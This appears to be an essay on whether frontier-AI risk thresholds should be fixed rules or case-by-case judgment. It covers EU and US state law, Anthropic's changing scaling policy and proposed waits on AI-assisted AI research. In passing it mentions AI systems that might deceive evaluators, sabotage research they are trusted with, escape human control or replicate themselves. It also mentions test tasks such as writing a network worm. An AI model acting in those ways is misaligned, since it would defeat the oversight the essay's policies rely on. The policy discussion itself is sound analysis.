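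Sunstein proposed accepting some of this softening as legitimate and letting officials and private citizens revise a rule's hard edges. Schauer similarly thought that judges might need the power to revise rules as a "pressure-release valve" when a rule would otherwise produce results too unjust or silly for a society to tolerate. In his view, American judges already give rules presumptive force. They follow a rule unless they come across a very strong reason to depart from it, and they do not look for such reasons in every case.

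Schauer was concerned with who should have the power to set a rule aside. He argued that if an institution may do so whenever that would serve the rule's purpose better, then for that institution it is not a rule at all. He imagined a police officer who concludes that it would be best to tap a suspect's phone without the required court order. Schauer did not want the officer to be able to rewrite the law on wiretaps, even if she was right about this suspect.

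Anthropic's position is closer to the officer's than to a court's. Its first policy would have automatically required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. The company later decided that the abilities described did not warrant those safeguards, and turned the trigger into a checkpoint for further tests. It announced the change and gave its reasons, which is much better than quiet reinterpretation. Still, the rule was supposed to restrain Anthropic, and Anthropic itself decided that the rule was mistaken.

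Discretion at the enforcement stage is harder to avoid. Schauer observed that societies find it difficult to punish people for breaking a rule when doing so turned out for the best. Suppose a developer breaks a rule by releasing a model that carries a 2% chance of catastrophe. In 98 cases out of 100, no catastrophe follows, and the developer can say it was right to release the model. A regulator who then imposes a heavy fine will look petty.

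As an alternative, Schauer suggested imposing no penalty if breaking the rule turned out well and a very large one if it turned out badly. This might work for a police officer, but it is a poor fit for AI. To deter a gamble with a 2% chance of turning out badly, the penalty might have to be at least 50 times what the developer stood to gain, and a company that had caused a catastrophe might be unable to pay. The regulator probably has to punish the breach itself, even when no harm follows.

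### 4. Unlike cases

Fixed lines put very different models in the same group. California's SB 53 covers a developer that uses 10²⁶ operations inefficiently and gets a mediocre model, just as it covers the developer of the world's most capable model. If the rule is a ban, the mistake does more harm, because the developer of a harmless model loses its sales and the public loses the model's benefits.

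Case-by-case judgment can also be unfair, because it can treat like cases differently. Two panels could examine identical models and reach opposite conclusions, and the developer who lost could not have known beforehand. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It would prefer third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough, with countries harmonising their standards of evidence. A single body hearing every case would be more consistent than a dozen companies judging themselves, but it would probably start relying on its earlier decisions, and developers would begin to treat those decisions as rules.

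Sunstein favoured another way to deal with unlike cases, "privately adaptable" rules, which settle who is entitled to what and leave the outcome to the people involved. In AI, a law might make developers pay for specified harms and let each one choose its own safeguards. The developer of a harmless model would then spend little on safeguards without having to persuade an official. This approach is less attractive for the worst harms, for the same reason that Schauer's large penalty is.

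Of the four premises, this one seems to me the weakest where catastrophe is possible.

Fairness to developers carries little weight where a mistake could cause a catastrophe, because lost sales matter far less than lost lives. Fairness is also a doubtful reason for preferring judgment in general. Sunstein argued in a later article, *Problems with Minimalism* (2006), that a general preference for narrow decisions, fitted closely to each case, is no easier to defend than a general preference for rules. Narrow decisions leave other people the burden of working out what comes next, and may lead to more mistakes.

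### Accepting some wrong results

All four premises depend on cases that a rule would get wrong, and Schauer never denied that such cases exist. For him, a rule is a generalisation that people follow even where it does not serve its purpose. A minimum driving age of sixteen keeps some responsible fifteen-year-olds off the road, and officials who let them drive anyway would be treating the age as a rule of thumb. But officials who may depart from rules also make mistakes. For example, if one procedure makes six mistakes in a thousand decisions and another makes ten, Schauer saw nothing immoral in choosing the first, even though people can point to the cases it got wrong. He thought the comparison would favour rules for some officials and judgment for others.

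A small calculation shows what the comparison depends on. Suppose that a rule holds back every model above a certain score, and a reviewer may clear models that it has caught by mistake. Let *e* be the share of held-back models that are really harmless, *h* the chance that the reviewer clears a harmless one, and *f* the chance that the reviewer clears a dangerous one. Releasing a dangerous model does *k* times as much harm as holding back a harmless one. The reviewer does more good than harm if

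e × h > k × (1 − e) × f.

Suppose the reviewer recognises 80% of the harmless models, and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad (*k* = 1). If the rule is good and only 5% of the models it holds back are harmless, the reviewer must clear fewer than about 4% of the dangerous ones for judgment to improve on the rule. If the rule is poor and 30% are harmless, the limit rises to about 34%. Judgment therefore looks much better when the tests are bad, as they are in much of AI.

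But the two mistakes are not equally bad. If releasing a dangerous model does 20 times as much harm as holding back a harmless one, the limit under the poor rule drops from 34% to 1.7%. The impartial reviewers in the earlier example cleared a dangerous model about one time in eight, so they would do more harm than good, even though the rule they were correcting was bad.

The expected harm from mistakes is lower when a reviewer can only add models that the rule missed, as the European Commission can, because wrongly adding a model does less harm than wrongly exempting one. Schauer noted that letting a guide dog into a restaurant despite a "no dogs" sign seems a smaller assertion of authority than using the same sign to keep out bears. With dangerous AI models, exemptions are the greater concern, even though they seem more modest than additions.

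Schauer's other defence of rules does not depend on counting mistakes. His book *Playing by the Rules* (Schauer, 1991) presents rules as a way to divide power among decision-makers. Even if Congress could improve the US Constitution by rewriting it, he argued in the article, it does not follow that Congress should have the authority to do so. Similarly, an official may be right to do what she thinks best, while whoever designed the system is right to stop her, because the designer has to plan for all the officials who will feel equally sure and be wrong.

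Schauer added that rules have little or no role where a single decision-maker both makes and applies them. A company's own safety policy comes close to that situation, so his argument gives much stronger support to lines that a legislature draws for companies than to lines that companies draw for themselves, which it supports only weakly.

### Not yet, or not ever

Supporters of judgment often fail to distinguish between two claims. The claim that nobody yet knows enough to write the rule is a temporary reason for judgment, while the claim that no rule could ever work is a permanent one.

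Anthropic says the current speed of AI development prevents it from giving "highly specific advance detail" on the deciding evaluations. It treats this limit as temporary and hopes its recommendations will become "increasingly specific over time". OpenAI likewise says that some of its Research Categories need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously, and that it may later track them as it does its main dangers.

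Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed the protections that more capable models would need. Anthropic found these lists "overly rigid" and now prefers to say what a developer must show about the risk and which attackers the argument has to cover. This criticism concerns what a developer must do once a threshold is crossed, not how to decide that it has been crossed. A reader could agree with it and still want a fixed test score to determine when the developer must make the argument.

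Anyone who gives a temporary reason for relying on judgment should be able to say when that reason would no longer apply. For biological weapons, a supporter of judgment might accept a fixed line once the scores on some test had correctly predicted, over several generations of models, how much novices improved in controlled trials. Anthropic's policy contains no such condition. The company cited the immature science of testing in October 2024 and gave a similar reason in July 2026. Twenty-one months is not long for a young science, but a company that benefits from flexibility has little incentive to hurry. Setting a date to reconsider the question, or letting an outside body decide when the tests are good enough, would make the reason easier to believe.

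Not knowing how to test a model is a temporary reason to rely on judgment, but it can recur with each new kind of model. If researchers need three years to learn how to test one kind and developers replace it in two, nobody will ever know enough to write the rule. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, much of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

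A better argument for the permanent claim is that danger depends partly on things outside the model, such as how quickly hospitals could treat a new disease or whether criminals already have something just as useful. Drafters can add clauses for these, as Kaplow's legislature could set separate speed limits for rain and snow, but only for the ones they think of. Schauer agreed that even a rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly may misfire in circumstances nobody could have imagined, but this proves only that rules will sometimes be wrong, which he had already accepted.

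People who think these decisions will always require judgment still have to explain how they would limit the decision-maker's mistakes, because they cannot promise that better tests will eventually replace the decision-maker. That task may become harder as models improve. Anthropic expects that AI systems may one day do much of the research behind risk assessments and be good at deceiving people, which would make much of the key evidence suspect. Both fixed tests and the wider evidence a human decision-maker would weigh would then be unreliable.

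## The case for combining fixed lines with judgment

Supporters of a third position think drafters can choose between rules and judgment separately for each of a threshold's five parts, instead of making one choice for the whole threshold.

Some parts of a risk threshold need much less science than others. A legislature can settle today that a review must start once a training run reaches a certain size, that an agency and not the developer will decide, and that a model stays restricted while the evidence is unclear. It can do this without knowing which test best predicts whether a model could help somebody build a weapon. Nobody can answer that question yet, so drafters can leave it to people who will have better tests. The fixed rules should be the ones that interested parties would most like to weaken.

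Interested parties will focus their efforts on whatever the fixed lines leave to judgment, so a combined system depends heavily on who makes those judgments. The four designs below give that responsibility to different people.

### A rebuttable presumption

A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that follows automatically from a fact unless the affected party proves otherwise. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk once it crosses the line of 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, and must also reduce the risks and protect the model against theft.

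Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so they will usually know before training ends. In the notification, the developer may argue that, despite meeting the condition, its model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument poorly substantiated, the classification stands.

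The Commission can designate a model below the line on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for this: the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, the results of capability tests, the model's reach in the EU market, and its number of users. A model is presumed to meet the market criterion once it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

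Most of the design's value comes from cases where the evidence is unclear. Suppose ten models cross the line, and the evidence shows that two are dangerous and three are harmless but is inconclusive for the other five. A regulator that had to prove danger would restrict only two models. If models over the line are presumed dangerous, the developers of the three harmless ones can get the restrictions lifted, and the other seven stay restricted. The burden of proof decides the outcome for the five unclear models, and it would decide more cases if the tests were worse. A presumption can therefore work with poor tests, as long as the legislature has settled which side loses when the results are inconclusive.

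However, a presumption becomes too weak if the Commission misses flaws in an argument that rests mostly on the developer's own evidence. If arguing against the presumption is expensive, or the Commission never accepts an argument, it becomes an ordinary rule that permanently covers harmless models.

The EU's version may become harder to defend over time. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve. The line, however, stays at 10²⁵ until the Commission moves it. More and more models that are far from the frontier will then cross the line, and their developers will have a good case for exemption. The Commission's power to designate models guards against developers who deliberately stay just below the line, but only if the Commission finds out what their models can do.

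### A line that starts a review

A fixed line can also require an assessment without determining its result. Under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, a model needed a full assessment if its effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) was at least four times that of the last model the company had fully assessed, or if six months' worth of later improvements had accumulated. Neither condition implied that the model was dangerous. The current policy bases the requirement on the calendar instead.

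A line that only starts a review can be set much lower than one that triggers a ban. In the earlier example of five models and a biology test, a line at 60 caught the dangerous model that a line at 70 missed, but it also barred two harmless ones. If crossing 60 led only to a review, the harmless models would go on sale a few weeks late. Such a line also makes it harder for a company to avoid learning about problems by not looking for them.

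Keeping the dangerous model off the market then depends entirely on the review. Mowshowitz has learned a good deal from companies' published risk reports, some of it alarming, but he doubts that anyone could specify a report that xAI, Meta or even Anthropic would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its own policy alongside it, and he takes this as a sign that it will use the first to satisfy the law and actually follow the second.

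A review also needs a decision-maker with the power to stop a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for a federal law, including compulsory testing and auditing. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he also wants the law to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

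The legal test for blocking a model matters as much as the line that triggers its review. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the Institute for Law & AI, agreed with much of the essay but said Anthropic should be judged on its lobbying. He said the company had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have stopped the government from blocking a model unless it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. If reviewers concluded that a model would probably become dangerous within a year, once users had built tools around it, they would have to let it through under the October draft but could hold it back under Amodei's proposal until its safeguards improved.

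Putting the burden of proof on the developer might not be enough either. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026), a researcher at the AI Futures Project, considers a system in which a developer must halt development unless it convinces outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgments under great pressure to keep AI progress going, and companies would continue dangerous development with the auditors' approval. But auditors who strictly applied the burden of proof would reject every such case, so Westover's prediction depends on them giving in to pressure. That seems likely if developers choose and pay them, and less likely if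 an agency does.

### A minimum that judgment can only raise

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. The announcement came weeks after Anthropic said that it had reached its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up its research, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Amodei called the wait an experiment and said that the company might lengthen it.

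Amodei suggested that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, with discretion for a qualified agency "to increase it substantially". The wait would apply to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes his reasoning. Amodei regards recursive self-improvement as a broad spectrum. At one end, AI companies have for years used models to write code that filters training data. At the other, a future model might build its successor with no human involvement. It is hard to say which activity on this spectrum goes too far. A waiting period avoids that question by setting a date, which an auditor could check against a company's logs.

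Suppose a developer would need 180 days to build its next model with the help of its current one, and that the new model would make research either two or ten times faster. During a wait, the developer continues its research at the old speed.

| Wait | Days to build the next model if research is 2 times faster | Days if research is 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 18 |
| 14 days | 97 | 31 |
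| 60 days | 120 | 72 |
| 90 days | 135 | 99 |
| 180 days | 180 | 180 |

If research runs at double speed after the 14-day wait, the developer does 14 days' worth of work during the wait and the remaining 166 days' worth in 83 days, so the wait delays the next model by only a week. At ten times the speed, the same wait adds about 70% to the time the next model takes. A fixed wait has more effect as self-improvement speeds up, which is when people would most want it to. It also limits how many times a year one model can help to build the next, to at most 26 with a 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait.

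According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on the next generation immediately. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if Anthropic can no longer stop its AI after six more generations of models, six waits of 14 days would gain humanity 84 days. This assumes that no progress happens during each wait. If research continued with the older model, as in the example above, the gain would be smaller. He also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless competitors have to do the same.

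Andrew Yoon, head of research at the non-profit CivAI, thought the longer waits were also too short, and said that nothing in the proposals would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams. The table supports his view. With a tenfold speed-up and a 90-day wait, the next model still arrives in 99 days, instead of 180 without the new model's help. A six-month wait, which Westover favours as a stopgap, would remove the whole advantage in this example.

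Critics on the other side think any such wait is too long. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a Hot Air column very hostile to the company, argues that the law would bind only American developers while Chinese ones carried on. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Westover replies that the United States leads by several months, and that this lead is more secure than it looks because much Chinese progress draws on American work.

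The wait exempts safety work. Anthropic's researchers may use a new model for security and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) as soon as the company has approved it for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. It would make little sense to keep the best tool from the people trying to make models safe. But a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably usually makes it more useful too, and a model that repairs security flaws in the training software may speed up training. Someone therefore has to judge which activities count as safety work, although the fixed date was meant to make that kind of judgment unnecessary. At Anthropic, the company itself decides this, and it also decides whether a model "advances the frontier" and is therefore subject to the wait at all.

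Only the legal version would be a true minimum. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a voluntary experiment that the company can end on its own. Amodei says the agency could lengthen the legal wait, and he mentions no power to shorten it. Discretion only to lengthen is safer, because a wait that is too long delays a useful model, while one that is too short could let self-improvement get out of control.

Even a legal minimum wait tends to become the normal wait. Companies that are rarely more than a few months apart have little reason to wait longer than they must, and an agency that wanted 120 days instead of 60 would have to justify the change to developers who were losing money. Drafters could counter this by lengthening the wait automatically, for instance by 30 days with each new generation of models, unless the agency decided otherwise. The agency could still shorten the wait, but it would have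 to do so openly.

### Principles first, rules later

The designs so far fix something at the outset, but Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with much less fixed. They argue that rules give developers certainty and are easier to enforce, but can quickly go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better to new circumstances, but leave developers less sure of what they must do and cost regulators more to enforce.

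They assume that the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are still new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. They therefore recommend that lawmakers begin by requiring developers to follow high-level principles, that regulators closely supervise how developers do so, and that governments urgently build up the expertise this takes. As practices mature, regulation should probably rely more on rules.

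The EU has built a similar sequence into the AI Act. The Act itself requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, without saying how. The Code of Practice supplies more detail until Europe's standards bodies produce a harmonised standard. A developer that follows the standard will then be presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. Each later step adds detail that the legislature did not have to know when it passed the law.

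The method depends on the regulator supervising closely from the start, when it has the least expertise. If it cannot, developers will interpret the principles for themselves, and the rules that eventually follow may just describe what companies already do. The rules may also never arrive, since a company that benefits from a loose principle can always say that practice has not yet matured. A fixed date for reviewing each principle would help with this too.

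Westover also considers the science immature but recommends the opposite order, with crude fixed limits first and judgment later. Besides the six-month lag, Westover suggests capping the compute that companies use for AI research and banning the use of any AI model made after January 2026 in that research. Meanwhile, researchers would develop a science of risk assessment. Westover concedes that, ideally, a competent organisation would decide at every moment how much AI research to allow, but thinks that nobody could agree on such an arrangement or write it into law.

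The two proposals conflict less than they seem to because they concern different parts of the problem. Schuett and colleagues mainly address how developers should make models safe, and a detailed rule about that would probably be wrong today. Limiting pace does not require knowing which safeguards work, so a law could set a fixed wait and leave the safeguards to principles. I think this is the most promising combination, provided the wait gives people time to develop better safeguards and companies use the time for that.

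### The American state lines

New York began with a broad principle and then gave it up. The version of the *RAISE Act* that the state's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of over $100 million. It also covered models distilled from one of these, meaning trained on its outputs, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. A large developer could not release a covered model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The thresholds for coverage were precise, but the standard for release was vague, and the consequence of failing it, a ban on release, was severe.

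Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislative leaders. The resulting 2026 amendments dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's SB 53. Both states now define a frontier model by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

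In both states, crossing the line mainly obliges a developer to publish a framework of its own design and to report serious incidents. SB 53 also lacks the EU's two corrections. A developer above 10²⁶ operations cannot gain an exemption by arguing that its model is harmless, and the state cannot designate a dangerous model below the line. The lack of an exemption matters little while crossing the line leads mostly to paperwork, but the lack of a power to designate matters more because a developer could build a model with a dangerous ability using less compute and have no obligations under this law.

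The revenue test creates another gap. Two companies could train identical models and have different duties because one earned $600 million and the other $400 million. Revenue is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford to comply, but a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

What a law requires of developers who cross the line matters more than where the line is set. Hot Air repeats a complaint that sample legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress put the line at 10²⁵ operations, about 1% of what the most advanced models now use. If the law required only a published plan, such a low line would mean some paperwork for smaller developers. If it required them to wait 60 days before using their own models in research, the complaint would be much more serious. Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, so a state could add a power to designate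 models, or restore New York's original ban.

The four designs compare as follows.

| Design | Fixed in advance | Who holds the remaining discretion | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttable presumption | The trigger, and who loses if the evidence is unclear | The regulator, which hears the developer's argument and can add models | Weak arguments succeed, or none ever does and the line becomes an ordinary rule |
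| Line that starts a review | The point at which somebody must examine the model | The reviewer, who may work for the developer | Reviews almost always end in approval |
| Minimum that judgment can only raise | The shortest permitted wait | Whoever can lengthen the wait, and whoever decides which models and projects it covers | The minimum becomes the norm, and exempt work grows |
| Principles first, rules later | The aim, and the body that supervises | Developers at first, and the regulator as it gains expertise | The rules never arrive, or copy what companies already do |

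## How company safety frameworks moved from fixed tests to overall determinations

Company frameworks used to fix more in advance than they do now. Anthropic's record is the easiest to follow because the company publishes each version of its policy with a list of changes. The table shows which part of its thresholds changed in each version after the first.

| Version | Part that moved | Change |
|---|---|---|
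| 2.0, October 2024 | Trigger and measurement | An argument that a model is far enough below each threshold replaced listed tests, and the trigger for models that can copy themselves became a checkpoint |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Consequence | Anthropic dropped its promise to define each safety level before reaching the one below it |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Consequence | Required security no longer covered sophisticated insiders |
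| 3.0, February 2026 | Consequence | Anthropic promised delays only in certain competitive situations, and stopped listing safeguards for future models |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Trigger | The threshold for automated AI research got a new baseline |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Who decides | The company's oversight trust gained more power over outside reviews |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Danger and trigger | Anthropic redefined its threshold for novel weapons |
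| 3.4, July 2026 | Trigger | The research threshold became harder to cross |

Some changes made the policy stricter. Version 3.2 strengthened a check on the company, and versions 2.0 and 2.1 added thresholds that the first policy lacked.

### The tests of 2023

Anthropic built version 1.0 around AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Each level paired dangerous abilities with the protections a model with those abilities would need. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2 and described level 3 in some detail. The company promised to pause training or delay release if it became able to build a model before it could protect that model properly, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

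Two abilities could put a model at level 3. The first was substantially raising the risk that somebody would deliberately cause a catastrophe. This was a general standard, and Anthropic was still working on the tests for it. The second was an early ability to replicate, meaning to gather resources, run copies of itself and survive without human help. Anthropic's threshold for replication was close to a bright line. It listed five tasks that would each take an expert roughly two to eight hours, such as writing a simple worm that spreads across a badly secured network, or setting up a fake copy of Anthropic's own service that steals customers' access keys. A model had ten tries at each task, at up to about $1,000 a try, and passed the task if it succeeded once. A model that passed at least half the tasks had reached level 3.

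Anthropic deliberately set this bar low. If a model succeeded at each task only one time in ten, and its tries were independent, it would pass any given task about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). It would cross the line by passing at least three of the five tasks about 77% of the time.

The policy also required Anthropic to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. Anthropic aimed to design the tests to trigger at one sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units and the tests trigger at 100. A model tested at 99 units does not trigger them, but it does at its next test, at 396 units, and training stops before it reaches 600. If the company tested only after every eightfold increase, the next test would come at 792 units,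 when the model was already dangerous.

The third number was 1%. A model counted as level 3 if it could gain the dangerous ability through extra work that cost less than that share of its training cost. Testing the model only as it stood would have been too lenient, because a thief who stole the weights could afford that work.

Even so, the replication line was less firm than its numbers made it seem. Anthropic called the five tasks "placeholders" and expected to change them substantially. If a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause training and analyse whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, Anthropic could write new tests, get the board's approval for the change and resume training. Version 1.0 therefore worked rather like a rebuttable presumption, with training paused while Anthropic argued that the test was too cautious, but Anthropic also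 decided whether that argument succeeded.

### An argument instead of a test

After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its policy and reported four lapses. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It had replaced the placeholder tasks without updating the policy, though an ambiguous passage in the policy could be read as requiring an update. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. The company judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk.

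Only the missing techniques look like a real safety concern, because they could have made a model seem weaker than it was. But Anthropic could report a three-day delay only because it had promised a fixed interval, and a vaguer policy would have given it much less to report. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better compliance tracking, though an outside regulator might have concluded only that it needed better tracking.

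Version 2.0 took effect in October 2024 and replaced the listed tests with an affirmative case, an argument backed by evidence that a model is far enough below a threshold. Anthropic required the case to have four parts. Staff must argue convincingly that they have identified the most likely and serious ways people could misuse the model. They must run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills. They must show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources cannot get useful help from it. They must also forecast informally how much the results would improve with further training and better techniques before the next round of testing.

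Version 2.0 was stricter than a fixed test in one respect. Under version 1.0, a model stayed at level 2 unless a test showed otherwise, so a badly designed test worked in the company's favour. Under version 2.0, if Anthropic could not make the case that a model was below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer now decided whether that case was good enough. In 2023, counting passed tasks would have settled the replication question, and two people who disagreed about a launch would have reached the same count.

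Anthropic also dropped the sixfold margin and the 1% figure. It now required its testers to match the effort it expected from attackers, and to estimate future improvement informally. Matching that effort may well take more than 1% of the cost of training. But an outsider could have checked the old figure against the company's accounts, and would now have to argue about which attackers Anthropic ought to expect.

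### The replication trigger

Anthropic later turned its bright line on replication into a checkpoint. In version 1.0, if a model passed half the tasks, Anthropic had to put level 3 security in place before training it further and have expert testers attack it intensively before anyone used it. Under the later text, a model reaches the checkpoint when it can complete a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. By then, Anthropic will "aim" to have met the level 3 security standard "or be close to meeting" it. The company will also publish a progress update and begin testing for the full threshold on automated AI research.

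Anthropic explained that it had set the original threshold partly to have something in place while it worked out what the threats were. Its later view that the threshold was too low is reasonable, because the tasks were only simpler precursors of surviving in the real world. But the company had deliberately chosen an early warning, which will always go off before the danger is serious. To show that the threshold was wrong, Anthropic needed to argue that it gave more warning than anyone could use, which is harder to establish than that the model was not yet dangerous.

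The next two versions changed what would happen after a model reached a threshold. In version 1.0, Anthropic had promised to define level 4 before training any level 3 model. It dropped this promise in March 2025, explaining that dangerous abilities do not come neatly grouped into levels and that it would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In May 2025 it narrowed the level 3 security standard to exclude employees with access to the systems that process model weights, reasoning that weapons misuse was more likely to come from many users bypassing a public model's restrictions than from a few employees stealing the model. Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards that same month, so both changes came shortly before the requirements they relaxed would have applied. Critics of self-written rules would predict this timing, though Anthropic's reasons may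 still be sound.

By then Anthropic had added intermediate steps to its pause commitment. If level 3 safeguards were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve quicker measures that gave the same level of assurance. If no such measures were adequate, the company would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause any training run whose model was becoming as capable as the one it could not protect. Anthropic thought the harsher steps "should rarely be necessary".

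### Version 3.0

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. It now separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the promise to hold models back depends on what competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
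| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments of this kind | To delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

"Highly capable" here means past the threshold for automated research. The table leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for changing the policy. Anthropic's promises to delay cover the situations in which delay would disadvantage it least, because it is either far ahead or among equally careful rivals. Even these promises depend on evidence about other companies that Anthropic admits it will often lack.

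Anthropic retained some firm commitments, including a promise to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they were. For later dangers, it replaced required safeguards with a published roadmap of goals and will grade its own progress toward them. It still uses safety levels to describe the protections on current models, but no longer uses them to specify what future models will need.

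Anthropic's description of the danger changed too. In 2023 a catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In 2026 the company's examples were existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. A disaster that killed 5,000 people would clearly have fit the first description, but it is unclear whether it fits the second.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. It could be clear that a model was approaching a threshold but not whether the model had crossed it, and this uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. Second, the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the protections Anthropic had envisaged for higher levels. As an example,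 Anthropic cited a report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which considered security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply with them, but decided that this would defeat the purpose.

### Moving the research threshold

Anthropic has reworded its threshold for AI that does AI research more often than any other. By version 2.2 of its safety framework, it had two such thresholds. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 left out the lower threshold. A broader threshold, covering AI systems that could sabotage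 the work people rely on them for, took over much of its purpose.

The upper threshold was a gain in one year equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 1,000. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024, larger training runs (4.2), better algorithms (2.8) and improvements after training (3) had together been equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 35 every year. Two years of progress at that rate would be a gain of 35 × 35, which the company rounded to about 1,000. Version 3.0 kept the idea of two years' progress in one year but left out the figure.

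In version 3.1, Anthropic changed the baseline so that the rate of progress had to be double what the company would expect without significant help from AI. Models could also now cross the threshold by being able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. In version 3.4, Anthropic required the rate to be double both the rate expected without AI and the fastest it had seen over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Continuing the trend also had to make further acceleration "likely", whereas in version 3.1 it was enough that the trend "could" lead to it.

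An example with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose chips are scarce, and progress this year would have been fivefold without AI but is thirtyfold with AI tools. Suppose also that 35-fold a year was both the 2018–2024 average and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much.

| Version | Rate that progress must double | Gain needed in a year | Does a 30-fold year cross the line? |
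|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | The 2018–2024 average | About 1,000-fold | No |
| 3.0 | The 2018–2024 average, with no figure given | About 1,000-fold, on the earlier estimate | No |
| 3.1 | This year's rate without AI | 25-fold | Probably |
| 3.4 | The faster of this year's rate without AI and the best past rate | About 1,000-fold | No |

Version 3.1 covered a case that version 3.4 does not. An uncharitable reader would say that Anthropic moved the threshold as the company got closer to it. But version 3.4 also brought back a baseline that people could look up, whereas nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI.

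Version 3.3 raised the novel weapons threshold for how much the AI must contribute, but lowered it for how much damage the weapons must cause. The earlier threshold covered AI that could significantly help a team make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Under the new one, the AI had to be able to replace a scarce kind of expert, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world, but damage comparable to COVID-19 was enough. A model that only speeds up a competent team might therefore have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

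### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, staff rated a model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: hacking, weapons, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. The worst of the four ratings became the model's overall score. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower after safeguards, and could continue developing it only if it scored high or lower. These limits applied automatically, but the ratings depended partly on judgment, because the company treated its example tests as illustrations.

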